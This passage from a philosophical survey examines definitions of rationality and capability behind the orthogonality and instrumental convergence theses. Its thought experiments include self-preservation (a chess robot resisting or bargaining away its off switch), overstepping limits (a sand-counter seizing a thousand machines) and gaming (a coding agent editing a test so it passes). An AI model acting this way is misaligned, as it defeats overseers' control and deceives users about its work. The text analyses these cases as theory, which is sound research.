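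Seth Herd, another commenter, objected that Southan's goals aren't really goals. He argued that someone who tells his boss he has the goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. On Herd's view, a goal comes with mechanisms that make a system choose what it expects to achieve the goal, and those mechanisms would also stop it from deciding to abandon the goal. Southan defines a goal only as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Herd's definition is more useful for predicting a machine's behaviour, but a desire isn't enough to make a system protect its goal. The system must also foresee that changing the goal will change its later behaviour. A robot that works from habit, for example, may pursue keys all day and do nothing to prevent an engineer from retraining it.

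### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Sometimes an agent's present goal gives it a reason to change that goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, accept the usual argument for goal preservation, in which an agent judges any new goal by its old one. They argue that when other agents are watching, changing the goal can still be the better choice by the old goal's standard.

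Suppose the chess robot can't reach its off switch, and there is again a 50% chance that the engineer will turn it off before it plays 100 games. It offers to do her chores for as long as 20 games would take if she removes the switch. She refuses, because once the switch is gone the robot will have no reason to keep its promise. If the robot could visibly change its utility function so that it hated breaking promises, she might accept. The robot would then play 80 games for certain instead of an expected 50, so the change would serve its old goal, which is only about chess.

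In general, Miller and colleagues expect such a change when the agent would do better by its old utility function, cares how others will treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe. The same reasoning applies to bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing.

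An AI that changes its goals repeatedly can end up with goals that are terrible by the standard of its original one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by each giving half weight to both products. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their current utility functions, the extra thumbtacks from working together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. In two reasonable steps, the paperclip maximiser has consented to oppose paperclips. It could have avoided this by making the first change only if it also adopted a rule against any later change that would be a loss by its original goal.

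These are thought experiments, but they show why goal preservation depends on an agent's surroundings. An AI far more powerful than everyone else gains nothing by reassuring them, so it keeps its goal. One that competes for survival with many equals might give up almost all of its original goal to become a better ally or a less attractive target. Miller and colleagues treat this as a problem for a strong orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence and goals can combine freely in any environment. They don't treat it as a problem for a weak one, on which each combination is possible in some environment. Unlike the timing problem, their argument doesn't need the wide reading, because the robot that changes its utility function is taking the means to the goal it has when it makes the change.

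### Accounts of promotion

This definition of "rational" also requires a definition of "means." Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. On this view, Bostrom's argument depends on the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin thinks this premise is plausible only if promotion is left unexplained.

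The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but more likely than what? Sharadin rejects three possible baselines:

- *Doing nothing.* If Artie will get a job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes his goal. But it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing does.
- *Not doing the action.* Artie will get the job if he writes to the chair of the department or to the dean. If he didn't write to the chair, he would write to the dean. So writing to the chair doesn't raise his chances, though it guarantees him the job.
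- *The probability beforehand.* Artie now wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that he will publish regularly, which gives him a 95% chance of tenure, and a 10% chance that he will publish sporadically, which gives him 75%. Otherwise he will publish nothing and have almost no chance. His overall chance is about 91%, so publishing sporadically would lower it and count as a setback, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

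Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with each other. Doing *x* rather than *y* promotes a goal G if and only if

P(G | *x*) > P(G | *y*)

Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes tenure, and publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not.

Bostrom's premise needs a stated alternative to extreme resources. If the alternative is no resources at all, the premise is plausible, but it would imply danger only where an agent had just those two options. Sharadin compares this to the claim that, almost whatever Brett wants, he would promote it better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. The claim is true, but it gives people little reason to avoid Brett. If the alternative is a moderate amount of resources, the premise would be alarming, but it is false for many goals. A person with $1 is as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum as a person with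 $1 million, and someone who wants to be middle class would do better not to acquire $1 million.

Bostrom's own examples are more open-ended goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi, where more computers would always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them, because pursuing them is harder than pursuing modest resources and can fail in worse ways.

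The other account Sharadin considers is based on fit. A goal describes a way the world could be, and an action promotes the goal if it brings the world closer to that description. Each grain the sand-counter counts promotes its goal of counting them all. This account can handle goals that are impossible to achieve, whose probability is always zero. But when a person with $1 million acquires one more dollar, the world gets no closer to one where he has the gum. Sharadin concludes that on this account, too, acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal only if the goal's content involves them.

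### A sand-counter that could use more machines

Suppose the sand-counter wants to count every grain on one beach before a storm. It can easily get ten helper machines. It can also try to seize a thousand, but if that fails, people will switch it off. The figures are invented:

| Plan | Chance of getting the machines | Chance of finishing if it gets them | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | – | – | 1% |
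| Get ten machines | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Seize a thousand, as a clumsy robot | 80% | 99% | 79% |
| Seize a thousand, as a skilful robot | 95% | 99% | 94% |

Although the two robots have the same goal, the clumsy one should settle for ten machines and the skilful one should try for a thousand. Trying for a thousand is worthwhile once the chance of success is above about 91%. This supports Sharadin's point that having resources is different from pursuing them, but the difference shrinks as agents become more capable, and Bostrom's thesis is about extremely capable agents. The goal doesn't have to be open-ended, since one beach holds a finite number of grains.

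The point about easy goals is more convincing. If ten machines gave the robot a 99% chance of finishing, a thousand could add at most one percentage point, and trying to get them would be a mistake if the attempt failed more than once in a hundred times. So extreme resources aren't the best means to every goal, even for capable agents, and how many goals they suit depends on the goals and the options available. Sharadin's comparative account is a good way to assess this. When a goal is either achieved or not, an agent that uses the account to compare every available action will make the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser.

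The fit-based account does worse on this example. Buying ten machines doesn't count any grains, so by itself it brings the world no closer to the goal. By the same reasoning, taking a bus to a concert doesn't promote hearing the music. An account that excludes such ordinary means is of little use for understanding instrumental goals. If we include what the machines later do, buying ten does promote the goal, and buying a thousand may too. Sharadin notes that defenders of fit usually combine it with probability, which brings back the comparison between ten and a thousand.

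The robot may also have other goals that count against seizing machines, as Thorstad had goals that counted against robbing a bank. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about self-preservation. A means-end definition therefore has to compare options by all the agent's goals. Otherwise the agent will have a reason for almost any action, and the definition will predict very little.

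### Limits on computation

As Heylighen pointed out, no real agent can compare every sequence of actions. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people and organisations mostly "satisfice" rather than look for the best option. They set a level that would be good enough, search through the options, and take the first one that reaches it. A sand-counter that would accept an 85% chance of finishing takes the ten machines and stops searching.

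Satisficing gives an agent less reason to acquire extreme resources, but doesn't rule it out. If the skilful robot happens to consider the thousand machines first, it takes them, because 94% is also good enough. Simon also thought that an agent's standard for "good enough" adjusts, rising when good options are easy to find. A very capable agent finds them easily, so its standard might rise until it behaves much like a maximiser.

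Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made the limits part of the definition of rationality. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they applied the standard to the program that an agent runs instead of to each of its actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better. Formally, it is the program *l* with the highest value of

V(*l*, M, E, U)

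where M is the machine, E the environment, U the utility function, and V the expected utility that results when M runs *l* in E. Time spent thinking counts against a program because the world changes in the meantime.

Suppose a quick program takes one minute to repair a function and succeeds 70% of the time, while a thorough one takes ten minutes and succeeds 95% of the time. A successful repair earns 10 points, and each minute of running time carries a penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 points per minute, the thorough program has the higher expected score, 8.5 to 6.9. If it is 0.5 points, the quick program scores higher, 6.5 to 4.5. On a machine ten times as fast, with the penalty still at 0.5 points, the thorough program scores higher again, 9.0 to 6.95. An agent that runs the quick program and makes an avoidable mistake may therefore be perfectly rational by this definition.

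### Who sets the task

If a user sets the value of a repair and the penalty for each minute spent, the definition again depends on human goals, as it did for Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner. The quick program would be rational for an impatient user but irrational for a patient one.

The remedy is to base U on the agent's own goal. What the agent loses by taking time to think then depends on that goal and its circumstances. The sand-counter loses a minute of counting for each minute of thought. A coding agent whose only goal is a passing report, and which faces no deadline, loses nothing by thinking unless someone might interrupt it. An observer still has to find out what the agent's goal is, and the evidence is harder to interpret than before, because a poor move may reflect a different goal or a sensible shortcut.

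The environment can also be a matter of fact, namely the situations in which the agent actually runs. People influence these situations without setting the standard of success. But the choice of environment affects whether convergence follows. If engineers almost never switch chess robots off, the best program for a slow machine may spend no time on off switches. If they switch the robots off every night, the best program will probably include some precaution, perhaps a fixed rule that it follows without reasoning about goals. A program that is best for its usual environment may therefore do nothing to preserve itself and be badly prepared when a threat appears.

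The machine is harder to specify without making the definition trivial. If M is a trained neural network with its weights fixed, only one program can run on it, and that program is automatically the best. If M is the computer chips, better programs surely exist for nearly every goal, and no current AI system is bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian offered a looser standard, on which a program qualifies if it would match the best one when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. This allows for slower programs, but someone still has to choose the machine. An observer could choose something in between, such as all the programs the network could become through further training on the same computers, and compare the actual program with the best of them. The coding agent that edits its tests would then be fairly rational if further training would barely improve its pursuit of a passing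 report, whether or not training would make it more useful to its user.

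## Whether a rational agent must also judge its goals

All the definitions so far measure how consistently or how well an agent pursues its final goal, without evaluating the goal itself. By these standards, a sand-counter that correctly chooses between ten helper machines and a thousand is fully rational. Many philosophers think rationality also requires an agent to respond to reasons for or against its goals. On their view, the sand-counter may not be fully rational, however well it plans.

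### Reason as servant and reason as judge

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If an agent wants to count grains of sand, believing that a storm is coming may change how it counts them, but only because it already has that desire. On the Humean view, reason can help an agent pursue the goals it has but cannot require it to have different ones.

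The opposing view, that a rational agent must also have appropriate ends, goes back at least to Aristotle. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, call Aristotle's model of rationality substantive because it includes this requirement. They call the economist's model structural because it requires only that an agent have stable, coherent preferences and intend the means to its ends. Their example is Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money and neglects his relationships. He is rational on the structural model because he consistently prefers money to everything he gives up for it. On the Aristotelian model he has the wrong end, because the appropriate end is the right amount of money, handled in a way that fits with the rest of a good human life.

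The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, and no false belief explains his choice. Parfit thought this preference was irrational in itself. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be intelligent, because he could be excellent at finding means to his ends.

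If reason can judge goals, rational agents might come to agree about them, as mathematicians do about proofs. That would be a second convergence thesis, about final goals instead of means. Agents that shared good final goals might still gather resources and protect themselves, but they would stop where doing so was wrong.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk from AI as follows:

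1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

They think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. If so, the argument is invalid.

The first premise is about general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. A machine with every human ability and more should be able to do the same. So the second premise is doubtful if it is also about general intelligence.

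The second premise uses instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. This makes the first premise doubtful. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already have superhuman skill of this kind, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A dangerous program would need a wider frame that included its own off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a program that can widen its frame as the general does would stop before considering whether winning is worth the losses.

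Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent Go program. On the usual account, the program can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. They conclude that no single notion of intelligence is both general enough to make AI an existential risk and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection. They add that badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage, and that they may have missed a sound argument.

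Their charge is serious, because a definition of "rational" or "capable" has to keep one sense throughout an argument. But the line they call arbitrary has a basis. The chess robot can assess off switches, batteries, engineers and bribes by how they affect the number of games it will play, so its frame can grow very wide without a new standard of success. To ask whether chess is worth playing at all, the robot would need a different standard, which a wider view of the world doesn't automatically supply.

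### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can, but he is unsure how often it would. People seem to do so more than other animals, which may suggest that a more intelligent agent would do so even more, but how often it does could also depend on its design.

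He thinks that reflection would rarely change a final goal, because the agent would judge any new goal by its present one. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, usually the one it already has. The exceptions are cases like those Miller and colleagues describe, in which other agents treat the agent better for having a different goal.

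The timing problem challenges this argument, but Häggström's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the argument. An agent with no reason to protect its goal could drop it, but would still have no reason to adopt a morally better one.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. More intelligence makes it harder to conclude that some thoughts are true, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. He says that "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false for an agent that only wants to win at Go, because for this agent negative utility means fewer wins. That doesn't fully answer Müller and Cannon, who were presumably thinking of the people who would die. His better answer is that the agent could accept, without caring, that killing everyone reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering.

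### Goals that an agent has to fill in

Häggström's argument works best if the agent's goal is already a definite standard. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximise paperclips" is far from definite. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never hold paper because the maximiser has turned all the paper into paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser is much less of a threat.

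No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the agent would have to learn its final goal. This raises a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the agent corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, so the agent looks for a version of its goal that best fits its other goals and its beliefs about the world. Coherence has enough content to guide this reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

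Following the philosopher Sharon Street, Petersen applies the idea to Parfit's example. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital and hide the scheme from her future self, who will remember every detail of it. Her preference therefore makes her a poor planner by her own standards, and an observer can judge this without appealing to what anyone else wants.

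Petersen hopes that reasoning of this kind will lead a superintelligence to ethical goals, and he thinks this is more likely than Bostrom does. But the sand-counter wants the same thing every day, so it doesn't have the problem Hortense has, whose preferences change every week. Petersen also cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Coherence may settle what counts as a grain of sand, and even rule out some goals, without requiring the agent to care about people.

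### Knowing what is right without wanting to do it

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that objections like Müller and Cannon's misread the orthogonality thesis. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral understanding. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

People do revise their final goals, so defenders of orthogonality have to explain why a machine might not. Dung suggests that a machine's final goals may be more like basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This comparison is not entirely convincing, because hunger strikers let other concerns override the drive for food. He also suggests that reinforcement learning sets a system's goals separately from its skill. Developers can train a very sophisticated model to maximise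 something as simple as a video game score, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because it earned points. These cases show that great skill can go with a pointless pattern of behaviour. They don't show that developers can give a system any goal they like, since a trained system may pursue something other than its reward.

Morality could also link intelligence to goals. Häggström describes three claims that, if all true, would mean a superintelligence acts morally: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three claims are true, but admits that if they were, most of his argument would fail. He had assumed that an agent could have a stable final goal of maximising paperclips, which is part of what he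 was trying to defend.

The combination has some support among specialists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, the view, in its strong form, that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. About 45% favoured the opposite view, which Dung thinks is more common among realists than among others.

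Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. Internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Likewise, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will conclude that its moral judgement wasn't sincere, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

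Dung's reply puts more weight on Häggström's second claim. If moral knowledge in the full sense includes motivation, being good at prediction, planning and even academic ethics may not be enough to acquire it. So it seems possible for an agent to reason well about its goals without being moved to change them. To show otherwise, Dung says, someone would have to establish that only an agent with certain goals can learn certain abilities. He discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If responding to ethical considerations includes caring about them, moral understanding without motivation may be harder to produce than Dung's argument suggests. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities using an arbitrary reward.

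Convergence on final goals could also be partial. Häggström pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The path can end almost anywhere under orthogonality and at only one point under the Tall Order, but there might instead be a moderate number of possible end points. A single end point would not necessarily be safe for people. If the true morality called for as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that followed it might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

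### Building good reasons into the definition

Wright and Sparks (2023) take a stronger position in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. They begin with Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model, in which a designer gives a machine a fixed objective to optimise. Russell would rather build machines that pursue people's objectives but remain uncertain what those objectives are, so that the machines have a reason to ask for guidance and let people switch them off.

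Wright and Sparks welcome this change because Russell's machine at least reasons about which ends to pursue. But people sometimes want things that are bad or pointless. On Wright and Sparks's view, a machine isn't really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do, however efficient it is and however well it satisfies human preferences. They don't require it to have the freedom Kant thought necessary for virtue, and machines may never have that freedom.

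The coding agent shows how the standards differ. It changes the 7 in the test file to a 5, and its own goal is a passing report:

| Standard | The user wants a working program | The user wants the test to expect 5 | Everyone wants a false report that will harm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own goal | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| What people want | Not rational | Rational | Rational |
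| What there is good reason to do | Probably not rational | Probably rational | Not rational |

The second standard depends on human goals. The third partly does, because the fact that someone wants something is usually a reason to provide it. But other facts also determine what there is reason to do, and the last column shows that they can outweigh people's wishes. Sparks and Wright make the same point about slavery, which would be wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, thought it permissible.

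So a definition based on reasons need not make human goals the standard. But the Aristotelian version relies on what is good for human beings, and it isn't clear what that would imply for a machine that doesn't live a human life. A version based on reasons that apply to every agent avoids this problem, but it requires an observer to settle many ethical questions before deciding whether a machine is rational. In practice, observers would probably use their own values, which would bring human goals back into the definition.

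A definition based on reasons also doesn't suit the convergence thesis. Under that definition, a sand-counting AI that seized a thousand machines for no good reason would not qualify as intelligent, even though it would still control the machines. Bostrom chose the instrumental sense partly because it is the most relevant for predicting what a system will do. He warned that a system can fail demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful.

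### Whether the instrumental definition carries values of its own

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, deny that the instrumental definition is neutral. They treat intelligence as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does, so they think anyone who defines it is choosing which behaviour is desirable. They use the name "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They argue that it prepares the way for machines that optimise their designers' goals and can't question them. People could instead aim for machines that help to decide which goals are worth pursuing and sometimes refuse the ones they are given, and the choice between the two kinds of machine depends on people's values.

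One answer is to use a different word. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. In a version of the paper posted online, he grants that "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" as a better term, though he keeps "intelligence" because it is well established. Calling the sand-counter efficient doesn't praise it, and we can still predict that it will look for more machines.

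Defenders can also say that describing a kind of machine is different from recommending it. Someone who wants machines to question their goals still needs a word for machines that pursue bad goals well, if only to warn against building them. The machines in the convergence thesis are also not especially obedient, since the chess robot resists being switched off.

These answers work for a definition used to predict behaviour, but they work less well when a company adopts that definition as its target. If developers measure progress only by how well a system achieves the objectives they give it, they have decided to leave judging those objectives to someone else. Even a definition used for prediction reflects a judgement that power over the world is worth studying. But that judgement doesn't determine which systems have such power, or whether those systems will revise their goals when they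 find good reasons to.

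## Defining capable as success across many goals

A sand-counter with one weak arm could choose its means perfectly and still count very little sand. The convergence thesis therefore needs a definition of capability as well as one of rationality. If capability means success at whatever task people want done, it depends on human goals. One way to avoid this is to average success over so many tasks that no single one matters much.

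Legg and Hutter (2007) worked this idea out in full in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then defined each part of that sentence mathematically.

### Universal intelligence

At each step, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns $1 when it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, but a good agent would notice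 if the coins were biased and change its guess.

The agent learns what counts as success from its reward. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but that would limit the agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would exclude agents that don't understand language. They therefore use rewards, as people do when training a dog.

An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect:

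V(π, μ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ]

Legg and Hutter cap the total reward from each environment at 1. This keeps the sum finite, and they don't have to decide how much later rewards should count, because that depends on when each environment gives its rewards.

The range of environments includes every one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Its weight is 2^−K(μ), which halves with each extra bit, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit one has a weight of 1/1,024. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum:

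Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Agents that prefer simple patterns do better, on average, when simple environments count for more.

The measure ranks some familiar agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a program that merely records which action has earned the best reward after each observation. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight in the measure, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action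 with the highest expected reward.

Nobody has ever cared about most of the reward schemes in the sum, and an agent's score wouldn't change if people's wishes did. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "non-anthropocentric". The measure is hard to apply because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with an alternative that is computable because it also counts a program's running time.

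### A ranking that depends on the description language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language of the program. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent P gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while agent Q gets nothing in the first and the full reward in the others. A second language describes the third environment most briefly and the first least briefly:

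| | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 | P's reward | Q's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Second environment | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Third environment | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

P scores higher than Q in language 1 (0.5 versus 0.375) but lower in language 2 (0.125 versus 0.75), even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can happen. They point out that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching languages changes each weight by a limited factor. But here a factor of only 4, or two bits, was enough to make it happen. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for simple languages and highly intelligent agents.

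Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give reasons to doubt this. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight, an agent that chooses heaven scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments. Whatever AIXI's first action is, under some weighting that action leads to hell and AIXI scores near the minimum. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores close to the maximum under some weighting. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

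Allowing only simple languages might not solve the problem. Leike and Hutter rig a language in favour of a policy by giving a high weight to a world that punishes every departure from that policy. The complexity of the rigged language depends largely on the complexity of the policy, so a language rigged in favour of "do nothing" could be very simple. One could instead require that the language be easy to translate into some standard language, but someone would have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify natural languages by how briefly other languages can imitate them, but the calculation had no solution.

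Human purposes can affect these weights, just as they can affect which goals an observer finds simple. For example, in a language where "repair this function" is a single command, an environment that rewards repairing functions gets a high weight.

### Why equal weights don't help

An observer can't avoid the choice by giving every environment the same weight. This is impossible with infinitely many environments, and with a finite number it makes the average useless. The "no free lunch" theorems, associated with David Wolpert, show that, roughly, every method of learning or search does equally well if all possible problems count equally.

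Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers, twice, and exactly one lever pays each time. There are four possible environments: the left lever pays both times, the right lever pays both times, the paying lever changes from left to right, or it changes from right to left. A learner finds out from its first pull which lever paid and chooses that lever for its second, so it succeeds on the second pull only if the paying lever stays the same. If the four environments have equal weights, the learner succeeds on half of its second pulls, and so does a perverse agent that always chooses the lever that didn't pay. But if each constant environment has a weight of 3/8 and each changing one has a weight of 1/8, the learner succeeds on three quarters of its second pulls and the perverse agent on one quarter.

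Some critics have argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply, because their weights aren't equal. They are right, but in the example the weights account for the whole difference between the learner and the perverse agent.

The best defence is that some weightings fit the world better than others. Levers that produced rewards in the past tend to keep producing them, and a computer that an agent buys usually still works the next day. The convergence thesis is about agents in a world like this, so it is reasonable to give more weight to environments with lasting patterns, but that doesn't determine which programming language to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An observer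 could avoid choosing a language by estimating the weights from how often each kind of situation occurs, but would still have to decide which goals to reward in those situations.

Another option is to compare agents only when the result is the same under every weighting. An agent that succeeded in all three environments in the table would beat both P and Q in either language. This doesn't work across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards one for its choice and punishes the other. Such comparisons can still hold within a limited set of realistic environments. If one robot can do everything another can and also climb stairs, it is more capable under any weighting that gives climbing stairs some value.

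### Goals that come from outside

In Legg and Hutter's framework, reward comes from the environment, so universal intelligence measures how well a system achieves goals set from outside. Suppose an environment rewards painting walls, but the sand-counter keeps counting sand. It scores zero there, even if it could have painted a wall in a minute. Across all environments, it might score lower than a clumsy program that pursues every reward, even though it is far better at achieving its own goal.

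Legg and Hutter grant that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. They include this system in the environment for simplicity. They don't let the agent control its rewards, for the same reason that Russell and Norvig don't let an agent grade itself. But separating the goal system from the environment doesn't make the goal the agent's own, because an agent that cares about sand can ignore rewards from a separate system as easily as rewards from the environment.

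They also say that if an agent had no desire to use its intelligence to affect its environment, that intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The sand-counter, by contrast, does use its intelligence, and the consequences could be large, but counting sand is rewarded in almost none of the environments in the average.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the agent's own preferences. An observer counts the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimisation power, in bits, is

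OP = −log₂ ( outcomes ranked at least as high / all outcomes )

An agent that achieves its favourite of 1,024 outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. In an example from the forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes has exerted 2 bits. This measure credits the sand-counter for counting sand, even if everyone watching would prefer a painted wall. The term can be confusing, because *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, applies it to Legg and Hutter's definition, in which the agent receives its goals from outside.

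The observer must know the agent's goal before using the measure. Suppose the coding agent could leave its project in any of 1,024 states. The test suite reports a pass in eight of them, and the function returns 7 in only one. The agent reaches one of the eight passing states by editing the test. It has exerted 7 bits if its goal is a passing report, but 0 if its goal is a working program, because the result is no better than the worst possible outcome. If the observer decides afterwards that the agent wanted exactly the state it produced, the score is the full 10 bits.

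The observer also has to decide how likely each outcome would be without the agent. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls this "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so an observer needs to know what makes a task hard before scoring success at it. The commenter also imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the agent's standards and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first button scores far more bits but takes no more skill.

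A reader of Yudkowsky's post made a related objection, that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. His fuller definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", separates skill from wealth better, but someone has to choose the domains and decide which resources count against efficiency. The separation matters for the convergence thesis because, if being capable already includes having plenty of resources, it is true by definition that capable agents have them.

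### Inferring the goal and the power together

Yudkowsky proposes that an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal use some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer how powerful the agent is, then use both to predict what will happen next. The improvement in prediction has to outweigh the added complexity of supposing that an agent with that goal exists. The measures proposed by Orseau et al. and MacDermott et al. also estimate how reliably a system acts on a goal while testing whether it has one.

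Suppose it takes 20 bits to state the hypothesis that the coding agent pursues passing reports and is good at getting them. Each pass is a 7-bit surprise without the hypothesis and almost certain with it, so after three projects the hypothesis has saved 21 bits, more than it took to state. In a language where the same hypothesis takes 30 bits to state, five projects would be enough. The choice of language can delay the conclusion but doesn't reverse it. Leike and Hutter explain that this is true of prediction in general, because changing the language can add only a limited number of errors. With universal intelligence, by contrast, no amount of evidence about P and Q would settle which language should be used to rank them.

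Yudkowsky adds that a goal explains a system better than a mechanical rule does when disturbances make the system's steps hard to predict but its end state is still predictable. It can still be hard to infer both a system's goal and its power from its behaviour, because the edit to the test file could be a skilful attempt to get a passing report or an incompetent attempt to produce a working program.

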